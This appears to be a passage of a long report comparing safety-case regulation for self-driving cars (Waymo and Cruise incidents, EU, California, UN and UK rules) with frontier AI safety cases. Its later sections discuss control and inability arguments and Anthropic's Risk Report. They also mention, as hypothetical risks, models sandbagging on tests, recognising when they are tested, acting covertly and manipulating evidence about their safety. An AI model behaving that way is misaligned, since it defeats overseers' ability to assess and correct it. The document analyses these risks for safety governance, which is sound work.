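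| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |

An outside study summarised by Smart Cities Dive found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is the weakest result, but it can be explained without faulting Waymo's cars, because a car has less control over the driver behind it than over whether it hits the vehicle in front.

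The average human driver is in some ways an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be useful, but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars would probably still be safer in that comparison, since a driver with half the average injury-crash rate would have nearly three times as many injury crashes per mile as they do.

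Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. No city in the data has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. So the comparison is strong evidence about the places where Waymo has operated, and much weaker evidence about anywhere else.

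### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while many people never report a real crash. The researchers read the reports from all the companies and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those kept, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

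This is good support for Waymo's main result, because another team reached a similar figure for injury crashes by a different method. It is only partly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo. No other company published its driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

San Francisco has one of the best results in Waymo's figures to March 2026, with 90% fewer injury crashes, but the IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. The two teams counted different kinds of crash over different periods, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police may explain the IIHS's low figure for San Francisco.

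These percentages also depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.57 to 0.93 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. A car with the same injury-crash rate in both cities would therefore look much safer relative to human drivers in San Francisco.

### What an average can miss

Koopman argues that being safer than human drivers on average does not prove that self-driving cars are safe. In his view, an average can hide careless driving, rare disasters and risk shifted onto particular people, and the evidence is available only after the cars are on the road.

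A self-driving fleet can cause fewer deaths than human drivers overall and still put some groups at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and the self-driving fleet that replaces them kills 50, 30 of them pedestrians. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 50%, and the pedestrians killed may never have ridden in one of the cars.

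Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, using data to June 2026. These figures rule out any large transfer of risk to pedestrians as a whole, but not to smaller groups that the published data do not separate, such as road workers or children getting off a school bus. In July 2026, federal agencies were investigating Waymo cars that had passed school buses in Texas that were stopped with their lights on.

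The school buses also illustrate the point about careless driving, because police can fine someone who drives past a stopped bus even if no child was crossing, and a clean driving record is no defence. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), would put more weight on the record. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he welcomed the institute's findings and said that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video".

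Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is a good reply to someone who wants to ban a whole fleet because of one video clip. It is less convincing when the same mistake keeps happening, because cars that share software can share a fault. A few similar incidents may therefore show how hundreds of cars would behave, whereas one person's bad habit affects only one car.

Rare disasters are the hardest risk to assess from a crash record. A fault could cause one catastrophe every billion miles and kill 20 people each time, perhaps because a bad update disables many cars at once. It would have about a 76% chance of causing no catastrophe in 270 million miles. Yet it would add two deaths per 100 million miles, almost double the overall human rate. Only examining the design is likely to find such a fault in time. Developers of frontier AI have an even harder problem, because they have no human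 baseline for catastrophic risk.

Koopman's point about timing follows from the mileage calculation. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that nobody may be able to measure safety accurately until many self-driving cars are in use. It also points out that early deployment might help the cars improve faster and so save more lives overall, though a bad crash could turn the public against them. While deployment is delayed, people go on dying in crashes that better cars would have avoided. But pedestrians do not choose whether to be exposed to the risks of early deployment, which is a strong reason to begin with a small fleet and to have a convincing safety argument before the first driverless trip.

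Software updates also complicate the timing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars may now differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at its usual rate it would have about 12 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that number, the company would probably notice within a month or two. But for deaths, the fleet would need well over a year to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have changed the software several times by then.

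Reimer also thinks human drivers are only a starting point, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand. Under positive risk balance alone, a company whose vehicles are already safer than the average human driver has no reason to fix the next fault. ALARP would require the company to make any further improvement whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

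### Ambulances and construction zones

Two sets of events in 2026 tested these arguments. On 8 July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the design was not good enough for the situation, even if nothing had broken.

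He did not name any companies or say how many incidents there were, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. Crash statistics are also a poor measure of the harm, because they count only collisions. If a car holds up an ambulance for three minutes and the patient dies, the death does not count against the car. An analyst could correctly report fewer injury crashes in a city where driverless cars were also delaying ambulances.

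The other events took place on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo told federal regulators in June that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo updated the software and began to restore freeway service in late July.

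The updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", based on the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

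Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the hazard was under control. Suppose a car that enters a work zone has a one in 200 chance of hitting a worker (the figure is invented). After 15 entries, the chance that no worker had been hit would still be about 93%. If the fleet grew and the entries rose to 300, that chance would fall to about 22%.

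Waymo's excellent crash rate is consistent with the department's finding. The crash rate covers collisions on surface streets, while the finding concerns a particular hazard on freeways, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Even if Waymo added freeways to the comparison, a dozen or so incidents without a collision would not change the result. In Wagner and Carlan's terms, the department acted on a leading indicator before a worker was injured, which would have been the lagging indicator.

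If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban may put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now make the same trips in human-driven cars. Human drivers enter work zones too, and a full comparison would need to include how often they do. But the ban seems proportionate, because Waymo had known about the fault since May and had already tried to fix it, and the ban didn't affect its service on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest.

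According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they are built for. Its average safety record is not enough to get the restriction lifted. The DMV will review the evidence and decide whether freeway rides can resume.

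## Governments start to require safety cases for self-driving vehicles, 2022 to 2026

California's DMV could order Waymo off the freeways because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars. Governments that grant this permission have begun to demand more than a summary of how a company approaches safety. The European Union asked for a reasoned argument in 2022. In 2026 California and a United Nations forum approved rules that require a safety case by name. The US federal government is planning standard driving tests instead.

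### The European Union asks for an argument

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers vehicles confined to a defined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must describe its "safety concept", the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and support it with a hazard analysis and test results. These requirements include most of the parts of a safety case, though the regulation uses a different name.

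The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A manufacturer has to show that its vehicle meets this standard both overall and in each type of situation that matters for safety. The manufacturer still sets the detailed acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data where they exist.

A national approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, reviews the documents and can refuse approval. It spot-checks whether the argument is "understandable and logical", tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults to see how the system reacts. This is a much stronger review than UL 4600 requires, because the reviewers don't work for the manufacturer and they examine the vehicle as well as the documents. But spot checks can miss a bad step in a long argument.

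After approval, the manufacturer must tell the authorities about serious collisions without delay. It has a month to report certain other problems, such as a vehicle operating outside the conditions it was built for. Every year it must show that the vehicles are performing on the road as it told the authority they would. The authority sees the results and can ask for the data behind them, whereas developers who follow UL 4600 make a similar check in private.

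Manufacturers using the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles can register only 1,500 of each type per year. This limits the damage from a mistake, but also makes it harder to learn from crash statistics. If each of 1,500 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), they would cover 75 million miles. American drivers cause less than one death, on average, over that distance. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical requirements for valet parking, so that the EU can lift the limit for that use first.

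### Cruise's incomplete account

Reporting duties help only if the developer reports incidents in full. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

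Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV said the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that it had moved again. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had let it "speak for itself" without pointing out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

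The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A safety case is also a developer's own account, so requiring one would not have solved this problem. The DMV needed the car's recorded data and a way to find the important part without relying on Cruise's staff.

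But a safety case might have helped before the collision. Cruise would have had to support a claim that, after hitting someone, its cars stay still until it is safe to move, and a competent reviewer could have asked how the car would detect a person underneath it.

### California's revised rules

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. It must also prepare a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware and software and the company's operations. Applicants must submit the case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, and the DMV can reject a permit application.

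Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. For cars, completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo estimates for the areas where it operates. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 14% chance of having none. The DMV therefore has to learn most of what it needs from the safety case and from how the cars behaved during the tests.

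Companies must report system failures, vehicles that get stuck, hard braking and miles driven. The mileage should let outsiders calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not do. Several of the other measures could serve as leading indicators.

The rules also address self-driving cars that block ambulances. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and when officials close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

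The DMV can now restrict how many vehicles a company runs, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A regulator whose only penalty is suspension may hesitate to use it over a moderate problem, and the freeway ban on Waymo shows the value of a narrower restriction. Some of the new rules took effect at once, and the DMV is phasing in the rest. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

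### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved two closely related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. It becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into its own rules.

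Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation (GTR) both require a safety case. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority reviews the case and can withhold approval. Countries that adopt the GTR may appoint a different kind of assessor. After sale, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events. Each vehicle must also record safety data that authorities can examine, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

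Regulation 185 will enter into force at about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) formally sent them the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote. As of December 2026, no manufacturer has to write a safety case under the regulation yet.

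Countries that apply the regulation will recognise each other's approvals. Manufacturers won't have to repeat the process, but people in one country will depend on how carefully another country's authority has read the argument. Switzerland asked in January whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants approval. China said it was preparing its own regulation, based on the global draft but more detailed.

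### Britain's principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. The transport secretary must decide that a self-driving vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before it can use public roads without a human monitoring it. The Act requires a statement of safety principles to guide that decision, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten principles in June.

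The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, as the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) reports.

The department has not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, so it has not decided whether authorisation will require its own safety case. It plans to check vehicles against the UN regulation, which requires one. Britain, where safety cases began, may therefore end up requiring them for self-driving cars through the UN regulation.

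The proposed standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which the department considers a higher standard than that of the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low for a machine, while others objected that nobody had defined a higher standard.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, because small trials would produce too little data and collision figures would arrive too late. The draft principles instead describe behaviour, including anticipating hazards, interacting safely with emergency services and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

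The department believes that vehicles that drive like careful and competent human drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible for everyday driving, but a car could drive well in every test and still have a rare software fault, which no human driver has.

After officials authorise a vehicle, they can still demand data and impose sanctions. Independent investigators can examine incidents, and the transport secretary must publish a yearly assessment of the whole fleet.

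### Washington prefers tests

The US federal government does not require a safety case. The main public documents on the safety of automated driving systems in the US are still the companies' voluntary self-assessments. In January 2026, NHTSA requested comments on the UN draft, including its safety case requirement, in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that accepts the global regulation must consider adopting it, but can decline if it explains why.

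NHTSA plans its own rule (RIN 2127-AM99) for assessing ADS performance with objective, repeatable tests. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, similarly says he wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and measure them with tests, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

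In its national strategy, the US Department of Transportation also promises the first federal standards for automated driving competency (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, 3 September 2026). NHTSA is asking to renew its crash-reporting requirement, with changes that it says will reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information (NHTSA, 2026).

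The American system of self-certification needs objective standards, so tests suit it better than safety cases, which someone outside the company has to judge. Some bills in Congress mention safety cases, but they would change little unless they also let an outsider read and reject a case.

### Testing set behaviours or reviewing an argument

Work zones, which Waymo's cars repeatedly entered in 2026, show how the two approaches differ. A regulator could test for the problem, or ask for an argument about it, roughly as follows (the details are invented for illustration):

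- Test: cones close a lane on a track. The car approaches at 65 mph, 20 times, in different light and weather, and must leave the lane safely every time.
- Argument: the car will not enter a closed work zone on any approved freeway, because it recognises every common way of marking a closure, receives warnings from road crews, and stops safely when it is unsure. The evidence includes the track tests, a survey of real closures, and every mistake the fleet has made near one.

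The best reason for the test is that it does not depend on the company's word. NHTSA can buy a car, repeat the test and get the same result, and it can hold every manufacturer to the same standard. Regulators would have learned less by relying on Cruise's description of its own car than they could from a simple trial with a dummy on the road.

But a car that fails to recognise one closure in 20 would still have a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs. More runs of the same test would lower that chance, but they would not cover closures marked with flares or parked patrol cars. A scene with ten features that can each take five forms has nearly ten million combinations. Engineers who know the test in advance may also improve the car's performance more on the track than on the road.

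The best reason to require a safety case is that its argument can cover situations nobody has tested. The company, which knows the system better than any regulator does, has to explain why good results on a test track should carry over to a freeway. The regulator then needs staff who can judge that explanation.

Regulators can require both tests and safety cases. The EU's rules require physical tests, and they also require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle remains under safe control in conditions the tests do not cover. Tests would give NHTSA a useful minimum standard and a way to catch false claims. But if NHTSA relied on tests alone, a company could pass them all without good reason to think that its cars were safe in other conditions.

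### Self-driving vehicles and the six questions

| Question | Voluntary reports and standards, from 2016 | Legal duties, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What do the authors claim? | In VSSAs, that the company takes a sound approach; in safety cases, that the vehicle is acceptably safe | The vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in stated conditions (EU and UN) |
| How do they find the hazards? | The company's own methods, with UL 4600's prompts if it uses them | Hazard analysis and traffic scenarios that an authority can inspect |
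| What counts as safe enough? | Each company decides | No more risk than manual driving (EU); at least as safe as a competent and careful driver (UN and British proposals) |
| Who can reject the case? | The company's own managers | Approval authorities in the EU, and under the UN regulation once it is in force; the DMV in California |
| How do the owners keep it current? | They revise it when they choose | Incident reports and yearly reviews (EU); reports of failures and mileage (California) |
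| What shows that it made anything safer? | Waymo's crash record, which cannot be traced to its safety case | No comparison yet |

Waymo built up most of its crash record before California required a safety case, so a company can have a good crash record without such a law, though Waymo needed state permits throughout and had chosen to write a safety case anyway. The new mileage reports may eventually let researchers compare companies before and after the 2026 rules, but other things changed besides the safety case requirement.

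## Frontier AI developers adopt the safety case, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, researchers and legislators were asking AI developers to show that their most capable models were safe, but rarely explained how to do so. A California bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination". That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* that developers write safety cases. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, that might follow if people misused a model or lost control of it.

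### How the first papers used precedent

Clymer and colleagues say little about history. They introduce the safety case as a method used in six British industries and cite a 2016 review for the number. They model their own framework on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out the effects of each failure.

Self-driving vehicles and security, the fields most like AI, had the least experience with safety cases. Buhl and colleagues, writing later in 2024, name nuclear power, aviation and self-driving vehicles as industries where safety cases are common. But Uber published the first framework for self-driving cars only in 2019, and California did not require a safety case until 2026. For self-driving vehicles, Buhl and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues, which described Waymo's method before the company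 had a formal safety case. Elsewhere they acknowledge that vehicles and security adopted safety cases more recently than other industries. For security they cite Alexander and colleagues, who had found that engineers did not widely use the method.

### The case for the method

Supporters have better arguments than the list of industries that use safety cases. One is that nobody knows how to write good detailed rules for frontier AI. The models change quickly and do many kinds of tasks, and even their developers do not fully understand how they work. A fixed list of tests might be out of date within a year, and a regulator might need much longer than that to change it. With a safety case, the regulator sets the goal and the developer chooses how to meet it. This also gives developers a reason to invent better safety techniques, which fixed rules do not reward.

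Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because the developer has most of the information and expertise.

The other main argument for safety cases is that written reasoning is easier to challenge. A company might release a model because it scored below a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. In a safety case, the company would also have to explain why that threshold was the right one, and a critic could dispute that explanation. If a safeguard later failed, staff could see which conclusions had depended on it.

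Buhl and colleagues add that there are only a few frontier developers and that they can afford the work. The small number partly answers Leveson's worry that American agencies could never hire enough people to examine safety cases properly, because a regulator could assign a whole team to each company.

They acknowledge disadvantages. The public can read a rule more easily than a long and partly secret argument, and different reviewers may judge the same argument differently. A regulator that lets companies choose their methods may also come to depend on them for information. This weakens the argument about expertise, because if developers know far more than the regulator, they are the right people to write the case, but the regulator will also struggle to find their mistakes.

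Buhl and colleagues suggest making developers submit safety cases before regulators can penalise them, so that reviewers can practise. Regulators would gain enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed a serious risk. This would be a sensible way to train reviewers, but the evidence might arrive too late to be useful.

Clymer and colleagues propose a stronger check, in which reviewers would also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Writing it would require someone to look for the evidence that a safety case author with confirmation bias tends to miss. Auditors would keep investigating after approval and could revoke it.

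### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one, but safeguards such as monitoring would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

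They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. They also rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide, and how well they would work for very powerful models. No argument received full marks on all three criteria. A developer could therefore build a model for which nobody knows how to write an adequate safety case. A British nuclear operator without an adequate safety case would have to keep its reactor switched off.

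### The inability template

The most detailed early example is by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Four of the seven authors worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They show how a developer could argue that a model is unable to give serious help to cyberattackers. In simplified form, the argument runs like this:

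- Main claim: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it in the stated way.
- Sub-claims: the risk is acceptable for conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and for novel attacks, which do not.
- A lower claim, under "conventional": the model cannot raise a technical person with no security expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
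- Argument: the model scores no better than an apprentice on exercises that require the same skills, and the testers did everything they reasonably could to bring out its abilities.
- Evidence: the test results, experiments that measure how well people at each level do without the model, expert opinion on whether the exercises are realistic, and an independent review of the testing.

The exercises are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to score, but they stand in for real attacks, so the developer has to show that a model that fails them would also fail at real attacks. Human comparisons are difficult too, because study volunteers don't have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

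The result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. In an invented example, an apprentice solves 50% of the puzzles and the model solves 30%, so the model appears to pass. But if better software tools and some extra training would raise its score to 60%, attackers who supply them will have a much more capable assistant than the one the developer tested. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to keep improving their methods until further effort achieves little. They also recommend cautious thresholds, because a government might have training data that the testers lack.

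The template includes "defeaters", which, like Toulmin's rebuttals, are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at. Another is that a company would be very reluctant to withdraw a profitable model, even if its safety case had failed. These problems would be familiar to many who wrote about the Nimrod. A newer one is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk assessment included a separate claim about it.

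The weakest branch covers novel attacks. The developer cannot test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. These promises are evidence that the developer would respond well, not that the model is unable to cause harm. This approach also does not work if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

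Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the "easiest" attacks first, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible for people, whose skills tend to build on each other, but an AI model may teach beginners badly and still save an expert weeks of work. The template also focuses on whether a model makes attackers more skilled, and the paper leaves to future research the case where a model lets them attack far more often without improving their skills.

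They call their work a proof of concept and say a complete safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible at the time. They also set no numerical limit on risk, because nobody could reliably measure whether a model met it. Other authors gave example limits. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment, and Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Over a one-year deployment, the first limit is 10,000 times looser than the second.

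### What developers have promised and published

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing safety frameworks, or company-wide plans for assessing and managing severe risks. By late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer, had published theirs. Goemans and colleagues describe safety cases as consistent with the commitments, which is weaker than saying the commitments require them.

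A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and describes the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case must show both that the model complies with the framework and that a model which complies is safe, so the developer has to defend the thresholds.

The British institute has mainly contributed research. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites an inability template on the institute's website and a 2025 paper on safety cases as a "scalable approach" to frontier AI safety. Three of that paper's four authors had worked on the cyber template as institute staff.

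Goemans and colleagues name Google DeepMind and Anthropic as developers that had expressed interest in safety cases by 2024. Anthropic published *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* that year. It outlines parts of a safety case for ASL-4, a level in the company's own scale of model risk.

Anthropic's later documents contain more of the substance of a safety case, under other names. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, used to require an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. The company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said this was becoming harder and more subjective to establish with confidence.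 Inability arguments were becoming less convincing, as Clymer and colleagues had expected. Anthropic still published a "sabotage risk report" on the model.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of models with certain dangerous abilities make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Third parties would decide which developers must make such an argument and whether it is good enough. This is very close to a safety case regime, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

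Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The argument has some force, but it makes "safe enough" depend partly on what rivals do. A nuclear operator is not allowed to restart a damaged reactor just because another company is running a worse one. It can follow that rule without falling behind less careful competitors because a regulator applies the rule to everyone, so Anthropic's reasoning also supports having a regulator.

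GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not follow. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Six questions for Anthropic's Risk Report

The revised policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports on its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is organised much like a safety case, although its title presents it as an account of risk rather than a demonstration of safety. Haddon-Cave wanted the British armed forces to rename their safety cases for a similar reason.

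The part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals, focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2". Its core argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment would probably be prevented. This roughly combines arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control. The claims are specific enough to dispute, but phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" leave the probabilities unclear.

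Anthropic looks for hazards by tracing specific pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Claim 7 is that this "threat modeling is sufficient", the kind of completeness claim that CASCADE requires of carmakers. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as underestimating the models' covert abilities or how often they recognise that they are being tested.

That second possibility could weaken several claims at once. Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Suppose each would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model one time in five (an invented figure). If the failures were independent, all four would miss such a model one time in 625. But if one misaligned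 model in ten could recognise tests well enough to defeat all four, they would together miss at least one such model in ten, more than 60 times the rate for independent failures. A fifth line of evidence with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

Anthropic decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Under the policy, a Risk Report gives the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Medical device makers also weigh risk against benefit, but most of the risk from a pump falls on the patient it treats. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who had never used it.

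Outsiders can review the report, and at least one, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has disagreed with part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Disagreement is understandable because one of the tests for automated research in Anthropic's policy is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, and nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI.

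METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is better than assessment under UL 4600, where a company can keep the result to itself. But METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed and too late to affect Anthropic's decisions about them that summer.

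Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to approve that choice and to request a review. The August report also includes a review by Claude, the family of models that the report assesses. An AI reviewer may notice an error that people missed, but Anthropic warns in its policy that capable models might one day manipulate the evidence about their safety. To rely on Claude's approval would be to argue from deference without first showing that Claude is a credible adviser.

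Anthropic updates the assessment in new reports, and between reports when a model makes the last one out of date. Its policy also went through five versions between February and July 2026, and the August report describes revised thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is unavoidable in a new field, and Anthropic publishes a log of the changes. But a reader checking whether risk rose between two reports also has to check whether the thresholds changed.

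Buhl and colleagues suggest a more definite rule for when to revise a safety case. The developer would allow in advance for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for a set amount of further training. It would have to write a new safety case once it passed either limit.

METR's disagreement shows that a published argument can draw informed criticism, but nobody has established that the report changed the level of risk. There is no record of past catastrophes from AI models to compare against, and GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

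### Auditors and the power to refuse

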